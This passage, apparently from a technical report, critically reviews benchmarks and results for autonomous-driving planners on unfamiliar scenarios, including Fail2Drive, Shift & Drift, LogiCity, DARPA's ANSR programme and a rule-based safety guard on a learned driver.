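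Images rendered from a reconstructed scene usually become less accurate as the car moves away from the recorded path, and the recording has no data on hidden surfaces such as the far side of a parked van. This is a problem for closed-loop tests because a car that makes a mistake also leaves the recorded path, so its next error may be due to a blurred image instead of poor driving. One check is to leave some recorded frames out of the reconstruction, render them from the model, and compare the perception network's outputs on the real and rendered versions.

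Gerstenecker and colleagues describe reconstruction as promising and cite two simulators that use it, NeuroNCAP and HUGSIM. However, they argue that existing work, including earlier CARLA benchmarks, does not yet offer a wide variety of unfamiliar objects and behaviours that a car can encounter in closed loop. They built *Fail2Drive* to try to fill this gap, using CARLA, which they describe as the standard simulator for closed-loop driving research.

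### Adding unfamiliar objects and behaviour

*Fail2Drive* groups its 17 scenario classes by what the car should do. In some, it should keep driving, because the roadworks are in the next lane or the red light is a picture on a bus stop. In others, it must steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, or slow down in an unusual situation, such as when the vehicle ahead brakes without brake lights. The remaining classes require behaviour that CARLA's standard scenarios rarely demonstrate, such as waiting at a blocked road for 60 seconds until the simulator removes the obstacle.

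Gerstenecker and colleagues added their own objects to CARLA, including 17 animals, altered stop signs, walls printed with photographs of a road, and a printed red light. The red light is a particularly good test for a hybrid system because if the network classifies it as real, the stopping rule will halt the car in the middle of the road.

Each unfamiliar route has a familiar counterpart at the same place, but the two are not always equally difficult. For the animals, the counterpart has a crossing pedestrian, so the comparison isolates the effect of unfamiliar appearance. For the fully blocked road, the printed wall and the pedestrians walking along the lane, the counterpart is the same road without the obstacle or pedestrians. The generalization gap for these three classes can therefore reflect both the unfamiliar scene and the added difficulty of stopping for something.

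Builders can also generate scenarios automatically. In *NeSy-CSA*, Chu, He and colleagues (2026) describe four main approaches:

- Fuzzing makes largely random changes to existing scenarios and gives priority to those that bring the car closer to failure.
- Guided search adjusts speeds and positions to achieve a stated goal, such as the smallest possible gap between car and pedestrian.
- Generative models learn from recorded or simulated traffic and produce new scenes like it.
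- Large language models turn a written request into a scenario.

These methods are good at finding failures but do not measure how common those failures are. If software tries 10,000 variations and keeps the 50 worst, a car that fails in 40 of those 50 does not have an 80% failure rate. The selected scenarios also target the weaknesses of the car used in the search, so comparing it with another car on them is unfair. Chu and colleagues add that a list of failures gives little guidance unless someone works out what caused them.

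### Adding noise to the controls

A car also reaches unfamiliar states when its steering and pedals do not do exactly what the planner commands. Canevaro and colleagues imitate this by adding noise to the commanded acceleration, a, and the commanded steering rate, r, which is how fast the wheels turn to a new angle. With independent noise, the simulator draws new random values at every time step:

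a_applied = a_commanded + ε_a, with ε_a drawn from N(0, σ_a²)
r_applied = r_commanded + ε_r, with ε_r drawn from N(0, σ_r²)

N(0, σ²) is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The benchmark has three levels of noise, with σ_a set to 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s² and σ_r set to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 radians per second. The noise resembles mechanical jitter, in which each error is independent of the last.

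A crosswind or a misaligned wheel pushes the car the same way for longer. For this, Canevaro and colleagues use an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each error x depends on the one before:

x_next = x + θ(μ − x)Δt + σ√Δt × ε, with ε drawn from N(0, 1)

Here Δt is the length of a time step, the long-run average error μ is zero, and θ is 2 per second. The middle term pulls the error back towards zero, and the last term adds new randomness. Acceleration and steering each have their own x, which the simulator adds to the command.

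For example, suppose a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the current acceleration error is 0.6 m/s², and σ is at its highest level, 1.5. The pull towards zero is 2 × (0 − 0.6) × 0.1 = −0.12. If the random draw is 0.5, the random change is 1.5 × √0.1 × 0.5 = 0.24. The next error is 0.6 − 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.72 m/s², close to the previous one. The correlation between errors fades over about half a second.

The same σ gives the two kinds of noise different strengths. At the highest level, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the standard deviation of the acceleration error is 1.5 m/s² for independent noise and about 0.8 m/s² for correlated noise. But independent errors mostly cancel out. If the planner made no corrections, independent noise would change the car's speed by about 1.5 m/s over ten seconds, compared with 2.3 m/s for correlated noise. This is consistent with the benchmark's finding that correlated noise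 was harder for most planners.

The effect of independent noise also depends on the time step. Halving the step gives the errors more chances to cancel, so the same σ produces less drift. A tester who copies these noise levels into another simulator should copy the time step too. Canevaro and colleagues intend the noise as a standard stress test, not as a model of any particular car's hardware.

### Checking that each scenario can be solved

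Failing a scenario that no driver could handle is not evidence of a weakness in the tested system. Builders can check whether a scenario can be handled by running it with a human driver or with an expert program that has complete information about the simulated scene.

Gerstenecker and colleagues extended an existing rule-based planner to cover their new scenarios. This privileged planner succeeded in 95.3% of drives on the unfamiliar routes and 97.0% on the familiar ones. With three drives per route, that is 14 failures in 300 drives on the unfamiliar routes and 9 in 300 on the familiar ones. Most routes are clearly solvable, but a builder should check whether the failures cluster on a few routes, and repair or remove any such routes.

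The high score of an expert that receives true positions does not show that a camera provides enough information. The expert's input identifies the printed wall as solid, but a car with a single camera may have no good way to tell. The score also does not show that rules generalize well, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert's rules specifically for these scenarios.

*Shift & Drift* uses the recorded human drive to check that each scenario can be solved. Canevaro and colleagues replayed the drive in the simulator and discarded any scenario in which the human caused a collision, left the drivable area or made too little progress. A person then inspected each remaining scenario and corrected the planned route where necessary. The replay check works only when the other traffic is also replayed, because the human path causes many collisions once other vehicles react.

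### Fixing the scoring

nuPlan gives a scenario a score of zero if the car commits a serious safety violation. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of measures such as progress, comfort and time to collision, which is how soon two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. Each measure has a threshold. Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several of them for the new cities:

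| Measure | nuPlan's default | *Shift & Drift* |
|---|---|---|
| Driving against the traffic direction, lower limit | 2 m | 4 m |
| Driving against the traffic direction, upper limit | 6 m | 10 m |
| Distance outside the drivable area | 0.3 m | 3 m |
| Minimum time to collision | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Hardest braking | 4.05 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |
| Strongest acceleration | 2.40 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| Maximum jerk (change in acceleration) | 4.13 m/s³ | 6.0 m/s³ |

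Canevaro and colleagues relaxed nuPlan's default thresholds because the defaults penalized the human drivers. The recorded drives scored about 90 with the relaxed thresholds but 65 with the defaults. According to Canevaro and colleagues, most of the extra violations were safe manoeuvres, such as briefly leaving a lane to let someone pass on a crowded street. The defaults suit wide American roads with few pedestrians, so a planner that copied a careful German driver would have lost points for it.

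Testing the scoring on human drivers is good practice, but the new limits are generous. A car may now go 3 metres outside the drivable area, which on many streets would put it on the pavement. At 30 km/h, half a second to collision is a gap of about 4 metres. An error in the converted map could also have lowered the human score, and relaxing the thresholds would hide that error. It would be safer to publish results under both sets of thresholds and examine each human "violation".

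The relaxed thresholds also affect comparisons with nuPlan's original scenarios, which use the default thresholds. The planners would probably have scored lower in the new cities under the default thresholds, so the reported drops may be too small.

*Fail2Drive* uses CARLA's driving score and success rate, but the infraction counts can be misleading. When Gerstenecker and colleagues covered parts of the stop signs with snow or stickers, one model's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. The model still recognized the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counted as an infraction. A tester who saw only the infraction rate might have concluded that the model could no longer read the signs.

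### Keeping the test set out of training

*Fail2Drive* forbids training on its routes, scenario definitions and new objects. It allows pretraining on any outside data, since nobody can realistically trace everything a large model has seen. A model may have learned about deer from the web, so "unfamiliar" here means absent from the standard CARLA scenarios.

The scenarios are public and teams submit their own scores, so the ban on training on the test set relies on trust. A team can also overfit without breaking the ban. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a system, each with a true success rate of 60%. On 100 routes, chance gives each result a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average, and the team may report this as progress.

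A regulator or manufacturer can use the public scenarios for development and build a private set for the final test. *Fail2Drive* includes tools for building such a set by changing objects, positions and behaviour without editing the scenario code. The private set should have a fixed limit on attempts.

### LogiCity, a city run by logical rules

Unlike *Fail2Drive* and *Shift & Drift*, which test driving, *LogiCity* (2024) directly tests whether a system has understood a rule. It uses an abstract city on a grid, where logical rules control every road user. For example, a road user must stop if an ambulance is close. At each step, software converts each road user's limited view of the map into facts, and a logic solver determines whether that road user should stop or go slowly, at normal speed or fast. Ascari and colleagues used this city for the shielding experiments described earlier.

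The builder can change the concepts, the rules or the mix of road users independently. The standard driving task changes the mix but keeps the rules the same, so a system that has learned the rules should handle the new mix. For example, a system might train with an ambulance and pedestrians, then with a police car and pedestrians, and encounter an ambulance and a police car together only in the test.

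The tested system has to learn the rules from examples or penalties. In the easiest version, a reinforcement-learning agent with a built-in logical structure completed 53% of its trips without breaking a rule, compared with 35% for its purely neural counterpart. In the hardest version, the figures were 15% and 7%, while random actions succeeded 5% of the time. A program that was given the rules succeeded every time. The logical structure helped, but even the agent that had it learned little of the hardest rule set.

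*LogiCity* also has an image-based task in which models predict what each road user will do next. When the models had to identify labelled concepts and then reason from them, their accuracy on the easy version, weighted towards rare actions, was 49% to 56%. When they learned from the final actions alone, it was 71% to 82%. The paper attributes the difference to perception errors, which do more harm when the reasoning depends on named concepts. The models trained only on actions may also have used reasoning shortcuts.

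The LogiCity simulator is deterministic and has no rules about sequences of events, such as "wait until the pedestrian has crossed." Other road users follow the rules perfectly, and the builder must make sure the rules never conflict or leave everyone stuck. This makes LogiCity useful for comparing ways to learn rules, but not for estimating how a car would drive on a real street.

### HAMERITT and DARPA's ANSR programme

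DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, has funded a large programme to test whether hybrid systems are more robust. The programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), uses drones rather than cars, and the drones search a city. DARPA's *ANSR* page calls a system trustworthy if it meets three conditions. It must be robust both to disturbances that experts in the field would expect and to deliberate attacks. It must have an assurance framework that creates and analyses different kinds of evidence about safety and risk. And it must be predictable with respect to a specification and "models of fitness".

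DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), sets a target of less than 5% loss in performance when evaluators change the meaning of a scene, for instance by altering the types of objects or how they move. By comparison, seven learned driving models lost an average of 16.3% in *Fail2Drive*, although the task and the measure were different. A separate team was to attack the systems and check their builders' safety claims. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory for this role.

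*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes HAMERITT, the programme's test environment, which supplies both camera images and symbolic information. For example, a drone might have to find a red sedan with a white garage to its right. It receives a map showing the search areas, the probability that the target is in each one, and no-entry zones, some of which apply only at certain times. For the first evaluation, HAMERITT generated more than 9,000 scenario variations in a suburban neighbourhood, differing in snow, rain, dust, fog, wind, foliage, camera noise and the drone's flight.

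HAMERITT can test perception and planning separately, which would be equally useful for cars. In a planning test, the drone receives a perfect report whenever the target is in view of its camera. In a perception test, it follows a safe path guaranteed to pass the target. A tester who also runs the complete system can then see whether failures come from the components or from the way they work together.

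Neither DARPA web page gives evaluation results, but one of the funded teams, at Monash University in Australia, has published its own. *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) combines neural perception with a symbolic planner and a "world model" that tracks each car's probable position and appearance. In five-minute searches, it located 61.8% of the targets to within 5 metres, compared with 29.6% for a baseline made of an existing image detector and an existing planner.

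The real difference is probably larger, because the success rate barely penalizes false reports and the baseline made many. The F1 score does penalize them, and at the end of a mission the hybrid scored 52.1% and the baseline 4.4%. *Shrinking POMCP* (2024), which also simulates drone searches, instead measures the share of reports that are correct, so a drone cannot do well by reporting every car.

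Cai and colleagues also measured what each component added. With the new perception and planner but no world model, the drone found 40.3% of targets, so the world model contributed more than 20 percentage points. It combines detections over time and discards impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall. However, the world model received a true map of every fixed obstacle, and the perception component had extra training in recognizing car colours and types, so some of the advantage over the baseline comes from additional information.

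These results do not show whether the system meets DARPA's 5% target. Cai and colleagues tested only in simulation, and they report averages over all the test scenarios without comparing familiar and altered ones. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, from Vanderbilt University, one of the ANSR teams, says the field's expected advantages "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples."

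DARPA planned three phases over 48 months from January 2023, ending with a live exercise at military sites. The programme's budget fell from $19 million in fiscal year 2025 to $4 million in the 2026 request. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) attributes the drop to a budget reorganization and probably to the programme nearing completion.

### Test tracks and agreement with reality

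A closed test track lets engineers test a real car, with its own sensors and brakes, without endangering the public. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site in Ann Arbor, has streets, junctions and traffic signals. To test how a car responds to an unfamiliar road user, engineers can repeatedly pull a dummy in a dinosaur costume across a crossing and measure when the car brakes.

A test track has only a few junctions, and developers who use it often may end up tuning their cars to it. Each run also takes time to set up, so a track cannot replace thousands of simulated drives. Engineers can add variety by sending simulated road users to a real car's planner while the car drives on an empty track. This tests the real brakes and steering in busy simulated traffic, but it bypasses the cameras.

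The track's other use is to check the simulator. An engineer can begin with individual components, for example by comparing real and simulated stopping distances on wet asphalt, or the rate at which the network detects the same dummy in real and simulated images. The next step is to repeat complete encounters in both places and compare the outcomes. Good agreement on familiar encounters is not enough for a robustness claim, as this invented example with 100 encounters per cell shows:

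| Pedestrian | Car yields in simulator | Car yields on track |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 97% | 96% |
| Costume | 92% | 78% |

For ordinary clothes, the simulator and the track agree within 1 percentage point. But the simulator underestimates the effect of costumes, which is what the company wants to measure. It predicts a loss of 5 points, and the real loss is 18. The 14-point disagreement about costumes has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 24 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps the simulated costumes are too clean or too brightly lit.

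A simulator that gets absolute values wrong can still be useful if it ranks systems correctly. To check this, the engineer tests several versions of the car in the simulator and in the real world, then compares the two rankings. If they match, the company can use the simulator to choose between versions, but not to show that the car fails to yield in at most 2% of encounters.

Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. It may not even be necessary, because a car could fail to brake for an oddly rendered crocodile in CARLA and still brake for a real one. When a car fails in simulation, the company therefore has good reason to run the same scenario on a track to find out whether the car or the rendering is at fault.

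## How learned, rule-based and hybrid planners perform on unfamiliar streets

All seven learned drivers that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested on *Fail2Drive* did worse on unfamiliar routes than on the matching familiar ones. On average, their success rate fell by 22.8%, or 15 percentage points (from 63% to 48%).

| Driver | Input | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Loss in combined score |
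|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | True simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7% |

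For the four learned drivers with the best scores in familiar conditions (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0), the loss in unfamiliar conditions depended heavily on what the car had to do. Their combined score, the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, fell by an average of 54% where the route required unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road, and by 34% where the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle. It fell by only 7% where the car had to slow down for something unfamiliar, and by about 4% where it should have kept driving.

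### The blocked road, the painted wall and the missing sign

In the blocked-road scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road, and the car has to stop and wait. TransFuser++ lost 26.7% of its combined score here, the smallest loss of the four. In one example, it detected the vehicle in its way but still planned to drive at full speed, and crashed into the vehicle. A stopping rule that received this detection would have braked, so a hybrid system could have avoided the crash without better perception.

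The painted wall is harder for a hybrid, because a stopping rule does not help if the network never reports a solid object. In this test, a large wall stands across the road. It carries a photograph of a road in four out of five cases and shows plain bricks in the fifth. All four drivers scored around 100 without the wall and zero with it. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the photograph. The photograph cannot fully explain the failures, however, because a combined score of zero means that every driver also failed at the brick wall. TransFuser++ did not react even though it also has lidar, which measures distance whatever is printed on a surface.

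Both of these scenarios have an empty road as their familiar counterpart. The roadworks scenario gives a cleaner comparison because its familiar and altered routes both contain roadworks. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign, the combined score of TransFuser++ fell from 33 to zero, while that of SimLingo, which uses only a camera, fell from 76 to 56. They infer that TransFuser++ had learned to recognize the standard roadworks by their lidar signature. PlanT 2.0 depended on the traffic cones instead. Its score fell from 100 to zero when they removed the cones and left the sign, even though it received the sign's exact position.

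### Why true positions were not enough

PlanT 2.0 takes object positions directly from the simulator, and a network turns them into a path. Its combined score on familiar routes was the highest of the learned drivers, at 86.4, but it fell to 64.8 on the unfamiliar routes. TransFuser++, which had to find objects with its own sensors, scored 67.5 there. Camera and lidar errors cannot explain PlanT's drop, because it uses neither. On one route it swerved for a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where CARLA's roadworks have cones. The error was in choosing an action from known facts, a step that rules are supposed to make more reliable.

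The rule-based expert also used true simulator data and scored 94.6 on the unfamiliar routes, 30 points more than PlanT. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules for these scenarios. Its loss of only 2% therefore shows that an engineer who knows about a scenario can write rules that handle it, but leaves open whether rules written beforehand would have done so. The most useful missing test would run the expert without the extension on the same 100 pairs of routes. A loss of only 2% would be strong evidence that its rules generalize, while a loss of 25% would mean that the advantage came from preparing for these scenarios.

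The expert's rules also had perfect information. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested rule-based planners with imperfect information by keeping UniAD's trained perception and replacing its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. The tests used HUGSIM, a simulator built from reconstructed real streets, and Look did not tune the planners for it. The best replacement raised the average score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best replacement completed the route with the same perception, so better planning could have avoided at least those crashes.

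Rules did not always help, though, and seven of the sixteen planners scored lower than UniAD's. All sixteen collided less often per step than UniAD's planner, but only the best two completed more of the route. The others drove more slowly and completed less.

### Newer systems on *Fail2Drive*

Learned drivers have improved since the original seven. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes results for BridgeDrive, a learned driver with camera and lidar whose combined score is 93.3 on the familiar routes and 78.3 on the unfamiliar ones. Its score on the unfamiliar routes is almost 11 points higher than TransFuser++'s, but its relative loss of 16.0% is only slightly smaller than TransFuser++'s 16.5%.

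Two newer hybrids add rules to learned drivers without retraining them. One is *AutoAgent0*, which checks each planned path against a set of rules. The paper adds its parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a learned driver that uses cameras. The figures are averages over familiar and unfamiliar routes:

| Version | Collisions per route | Success |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
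| With the rule-based check | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With better scene facts as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| Complete system with true scene facts | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The rule-based check alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes successfully because the check could only brake when it rejected a dangerous path. Other safeguards in the same paper also reduced success. On the unfamiliar routes, a rule that braked at unsafe distances lowered the success rate from 52.5% to 45.0%, and a monitor that slowed the car when the network's output was uncertain lowered it to 32.5%.

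Success rose when *AutoAgent0* could also propose manoeuvres, such as reversing and then driving round an obstacle, but there were more collisions than with braking alone. On the unfamiliar routes, the complete system raised success from 52.7% to 81.0%. Some of this gain comes from extra detectors and a lidar that SparseDriveV2 does not have. The system also uses a large vision-language model to choose each recovery manoeuvre, which typically takes 4.7 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 65 metres in that time, so the method is better suited to a stopped car than a moving one.

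*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines learned and rule-based planning more closely. A vision-language model identifies a task, such as passing an obstacle, and a hand-coded "skill" works out the geometry and timing. The car can take its steering from the learned driver and its speed from the skill at the same time.

Huang and colleagues developed this system on Bench2Drive, froze it, and ran it on *Fail2Drive*. With a learned driver called AutoMoT, success rose from 64% to 82%. This comes much closer than the extended expert to testing rules on scenarios they were not prepared for. But the success rates average familiar and unfamiliar routes, so the generalization gap can't be calculated from them.

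AI coding agents then revised the skills and the rules that coordinate them, using records from 68 of the benchmark's 200 routes. On the other 132 routes, the revised system succeeded 94.7% of the time, compared with 68.9% for AutoMoT alone. Those 132 routes may contain the same kinds of scenario as the 68 used for the revision, so this result has much the same weakness as the extended expert's.

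Huang and colleagues also tested the contribution of the system's parts by driving 62 Bench2Drive routes once each. AutoMoT alone succeeded on 39 routes, and adding extra perception and a safety filter raised this only to 41. The complete system succeeded on 60. When they replaced AutoMoT with a rule-based path planner and kept the skills, the system succeeded on only 27. They had developed the system on this benchmark, which inflates the score of 60, but the low score without AutoMoT indicates that the skills relied on good learned paths.

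### Five planners in new cities

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro and colleagues tested five planners that had all done well on nuPlan's own scenarios. Like PlanT 2.0, these planners receive true positions.

PDM-Closed is entirely rule-based. It follows the centre of the lane and generates several candidate trajectories, using the Intelligent Driver Model to set their speeds. It then scores the candidates and drives the best one. According to Look, the scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's own score.

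PLUTO is a hybrid planner in which a network trained to imitate human drivers proposes several trajectories and assigns each a confidence. A rule-based layer simulates the leading proposals, scores them for safety and progress, and chooses one by combining this score with the network's confidence.

CaRL is a network that learned to drive through reinforcement learning, by trial and error in a simulator with rewards for progress, safety and comfort. The other two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, imitate human drivers and have no rule layer in this test.

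These designs can behave differently when, for example, a delivery van blocks the lane and the opposite lane is free. PDM-Closed's candidate paths all stay close to its own lane, so its best option is to stop behind the van. PLUTO's rules can select a path around the van only if the network has proposed one. CaRL may have learned to pull out. In one example from Canevaro and colleagues, it pulled out to pass parked vehicles while most of the other planners stayed behind them.

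On older tests, such planners were hard to tell apart. PDM-Closed won the original nuPlan challenge, and on Val14, a standard set of nuPlan scenarios from the regions where the planners had trained, four of the five score between 89 and 94. A later set, Test14-hard, favours PLUTO over PDM-Closed, but its designers chose scenarios that PDM-Closed found hard. The interPlan benchmark added 80 handmade scenarios with more difficult interactions, too few for a broad comparison. The new cities separate the planners much more clearly:

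| Planner | Val14, replayed traffic | New cities, replayed traffic | New cities, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.84 | 48.07 | 49.95 |
| PLUTO (hybrid) | 92.88 | 36.74 | 63.03 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.27 | 34.00 | 49.44 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.87 | 37.49 | 49.39 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.87 | 72.57 | 70.27 |

The hybrid lost 56 points with replayed traffic, more than the 45 lost by the purely rule-based planner, but it came second with reactive traffic. PLUTO's two scores differ too much for either to be a good summary of how it handles unfamiliar streets.

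Much of the difference between planners comes from Sindelfingen, the town with the most scenarios. With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scored 27 there, PLUTO 12 and CaRL 74. Across the other four cities, weighted by number of scenarios, PDM-Closed averages 63, PLUTO 55 and CaRL 72. Excluding Sindelfingen reduces CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed from 24.5 points to about 9, and in Munich the two are practically level. In San Francisco with reactive traffic, PLUTO scored 88.3, slightly more than CaRL and 4 points below its score on Val14. Perhaps Sindelfingen's streets are especially difficult for planners that follow lanes, or perhaps its converted map suits them badly. Finding out would require examining the individual scenarios.

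### Collisions and failure to make progress

A planner in nuPlan can get zero for a scenario either by causing a collision or by covering less than 20% of the distance that the human driver covered. The average score treats these failures alike, although one may kill someone and the other usually blocks the road. This table gives the share of scenarios in the new cities with each kind of failure:

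| Planner | Collision, replayed | Too little progress, replayed | Collision, reactive | Too little progress, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 10.8% | 33.3% | 9.9% | 32.2% |
| PLUTO | 11.0% | 47.3% | 10.7% | 17.4% |
| PlanTF | 14.0% | 47.6% | 16.2% | 24.8% |
| Diffusion Planner | 21.1% | 36.7% | 28.0% | 9.9% |
| CaRL | 10.8% | 8.6% | 15.6% | 6.8% |

With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed, PLUTO and CaRL caused collisions about equally often. CaRL scored much higher because it rarely got stuck and so made more progress. PLUTO's score improved in reactive traffic, also almost entirely because it made more progress. The share of scenarios in which it barely moved fell from 47% to 17%, while its collision rate hardly changed.

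Canevaro and colleagues conclude that imitation planners tend to fail dangerously, while rule-based planners tend to fail conservatively. Diffusion Planner fits the first description, especially in reactive traffic, where it kept moving and caused a collision in 28% of scenarios. PlanTF fits it less well because, with replayed traffic, it most often failed by making too little progress, and it got stuck more often than the rule-based PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed is conservative only by comparison, since it still caused a collision in about one in ten scenarios.

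They also describe CaRL as maintaining both safety and progress. In reactive traffic, however, it caused collisions in 15.6% of scenarios, more than 1.5 times the rate of PDM-Closed. This may be partly because it drove further, covering 84% of the human driver's distance on average, compared with 53% for PDM-Closed and 61% for PLUTO. Dividing each collision rate by this progress gives roughly 19 collisions per 100 full-length drives for CaRL, 19 for PDM-Closed and 18 for PLUTO. With replayed traffic, the same calculation gives 13 for CaRL, 21 for PDM-Closed and 28 for PLUTO. CaRL therefore has a clear safety advantage per distance only in replayed traffic.

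Anyone comparing planners for a safety case should therefore ask for separate figures on collisions and progress. A company could lower a planner's collision rate by making it wait more often, and a planner that collides more often can still get a high average score by making more progress.

### Testing the explanations

Canevaro and colleagues offer three possible reasons for CaRL's strong results. Its reward matches what the benchmark measures, its trial-and-error training took it into states that human drivers rarely reach, and it trained with both replayed and reactive traffic. All three are plausible, but the benchmark can't separate them because it compares finished planners that also differ in their networks and training data. Testing the second reason, for example, would require retraining CaRL with less exploration and changing nothing else. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating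 these causes to future work.

The other planners' results provide a partial check on the first reason. PDM-Closed also chooses its path using a close copy of nuPlan's score, yet it lost almost half its points, so an objective that matches the benchmark is not sufficient. PDM-Closed may evaluate its candidate paths well but have no good one to choose in a crowded street. That would be a limit of its particular candidates, and another rule-based planner could generate more varied ones. The benchmark includes only one purely rule-based planner and one trained by reinforcement learning, so its results cannot show that either approach is generally better.

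Canevaro and colleagues suggest that PLUTO improved in reactive traffic because its rule layer benefits from the larger gaps that simulated vehicles may leave. The other planners' results do not support this well. PLUTO gained 26 points, but PlanTF gained 15 and Diffusion Planner 12 without a rule layer, while PDM-Closed, which uses only rules, gained 2. Reactive traffic apparently helps planners that imitate humans, and the rule layer may or may not add to this.

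Running PLUTO without its rule layer would settle the matter. A similar comparison exists for Diffusion Planner on familiar scenarios. For reactive traffic on Val14, Look lists published scores of 82.8 for the network alone and 92.9 with an added rule-based refinement step. Canevaro and colleagues' Val14 scores for Diffusion Planner match the version without refinement. Running both versions in the new cities would show whether the 10-point benefit of the rules holds there, as builders of hybrid systems usually want to claim.

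### Noise in the controls

The second part of *Shift & Drift* adds noise to the controls. With replayed traffic, the strongest correlated noise, which pushes the car the same way for a while, had these effects:

| Planner | Val14, no noise | Val14, strongest noise | New cities, no noise | New cities, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 29.8 |
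| PlanTF | 84.3 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

On Val14, CaRL lost 7 points, PDM-Closed 22 and PLUTO 29, while the two imitation planners without rules lost 37 and 42. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic. PDM-Closed can correct such a drift because its rules always steer the car back to the lane centre. PLUTO's rule layer may help explain why it lost less than the two pure imitation planners, but its network and training also differ from theirs.

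Canevaro and colleagues attribute CaRL's stability to the random actions it tried during training, which forced it to learn how to recover. The imitation planners had also trained with artificially disturbed starting states, so practice with disturbances alone does not explain the difference. CaRL's training also reflected the later consequences of its corrections, whereas the imitation planners only learned to copy what a human did next. The benchmark does not separate the effect of this difference from CaRL's other advantages.

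In the new cities, the same noise lowered every planner's score by less than it did on Val14. PDM-Closed, for instance, lost 7 points instead of 22. The combined loss from noise and new streets is smaller than the sum of the two separate losses, although Canevaro and colleagues describe the noise as compounding the difficulty of the new streets. A likely reason for the smaller loss is that a scenario that already scores zero cannot score lower, and a car stuck behind a parked van has little opportunity to drift. A small loss under noise therefore suggests robustness only if the planner drove well without the noise.

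## Checking one claim in full, a rule-based guard on a learned driver

In August 2026, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reported that a rule-based safety guard improves a strong learned driver on unfamiliar routes without retraining. The main results were a 15% higher success rate and up to 53% fewer collisions, with an unchanged driving score. The driver is TransFuser v6 (TFv6), which Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LEAD*. TFv6 uses cameras, lidar and radar, and was trained on 73 hours of simulated driving by a rule-based expert.

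The study tests the guard in closed loop and reports enough numbers for a reader to redo most of the arithmetic. The guard probably prevents collisions on unfamiliar routes, but the number it prevents and its drawbacks elsewhere are less certain than the headline claim suggests.

### The five rules

Four of the guard's rules limit the pedals and one limits the steering:

- The collision rule blocks the throttle, and then brakes, for a solid object on the path that the network plans to drive.
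- The speed rule reduces the throttle above the urban speed limit and brakes gently if that is not enough.
- The red-light rule caps the car's speed at one from which it can still stop at the line. The cap is weaker when the network is less confident that the light is red.
- The pedestrian rule works the same way for anyone in, or about to enter, the crossing area ahead, and assumes the worst-case closing speed.
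- The steering rule allows less steering at higher speed. The limit falls with the square of the speed, so at 20 m/s the car may use only a quarter of the steering it may use at 10 m/s, down to a fixed minimum.

The collision rule is the most important for unfamiliar scenes, because its radar channel does not need to recognize the object. The rule ignores anything outside a corridor around the planned path, so the car does not brake for every vehicle parked at the kerb. When the network plans to steer around an obstacle, the corridor narrows and the guard allows the manoeuvre. The guard therefore relies on a path planned by the network it is supposed to check. If the network plans a swerve that is slightly too small, the narrower corridor may miss the obstacle.

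The simulated radar is also more reliable than real radar. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues point out in *Supplementary Material for LEAD* that CARLA's radar has no ghost detections or ground clutter, measures speed exactly and works equally well in rain. A guard that brakes for any radar return on its path would raise more false alarms on a real street.

### From stopping distance to pedal command

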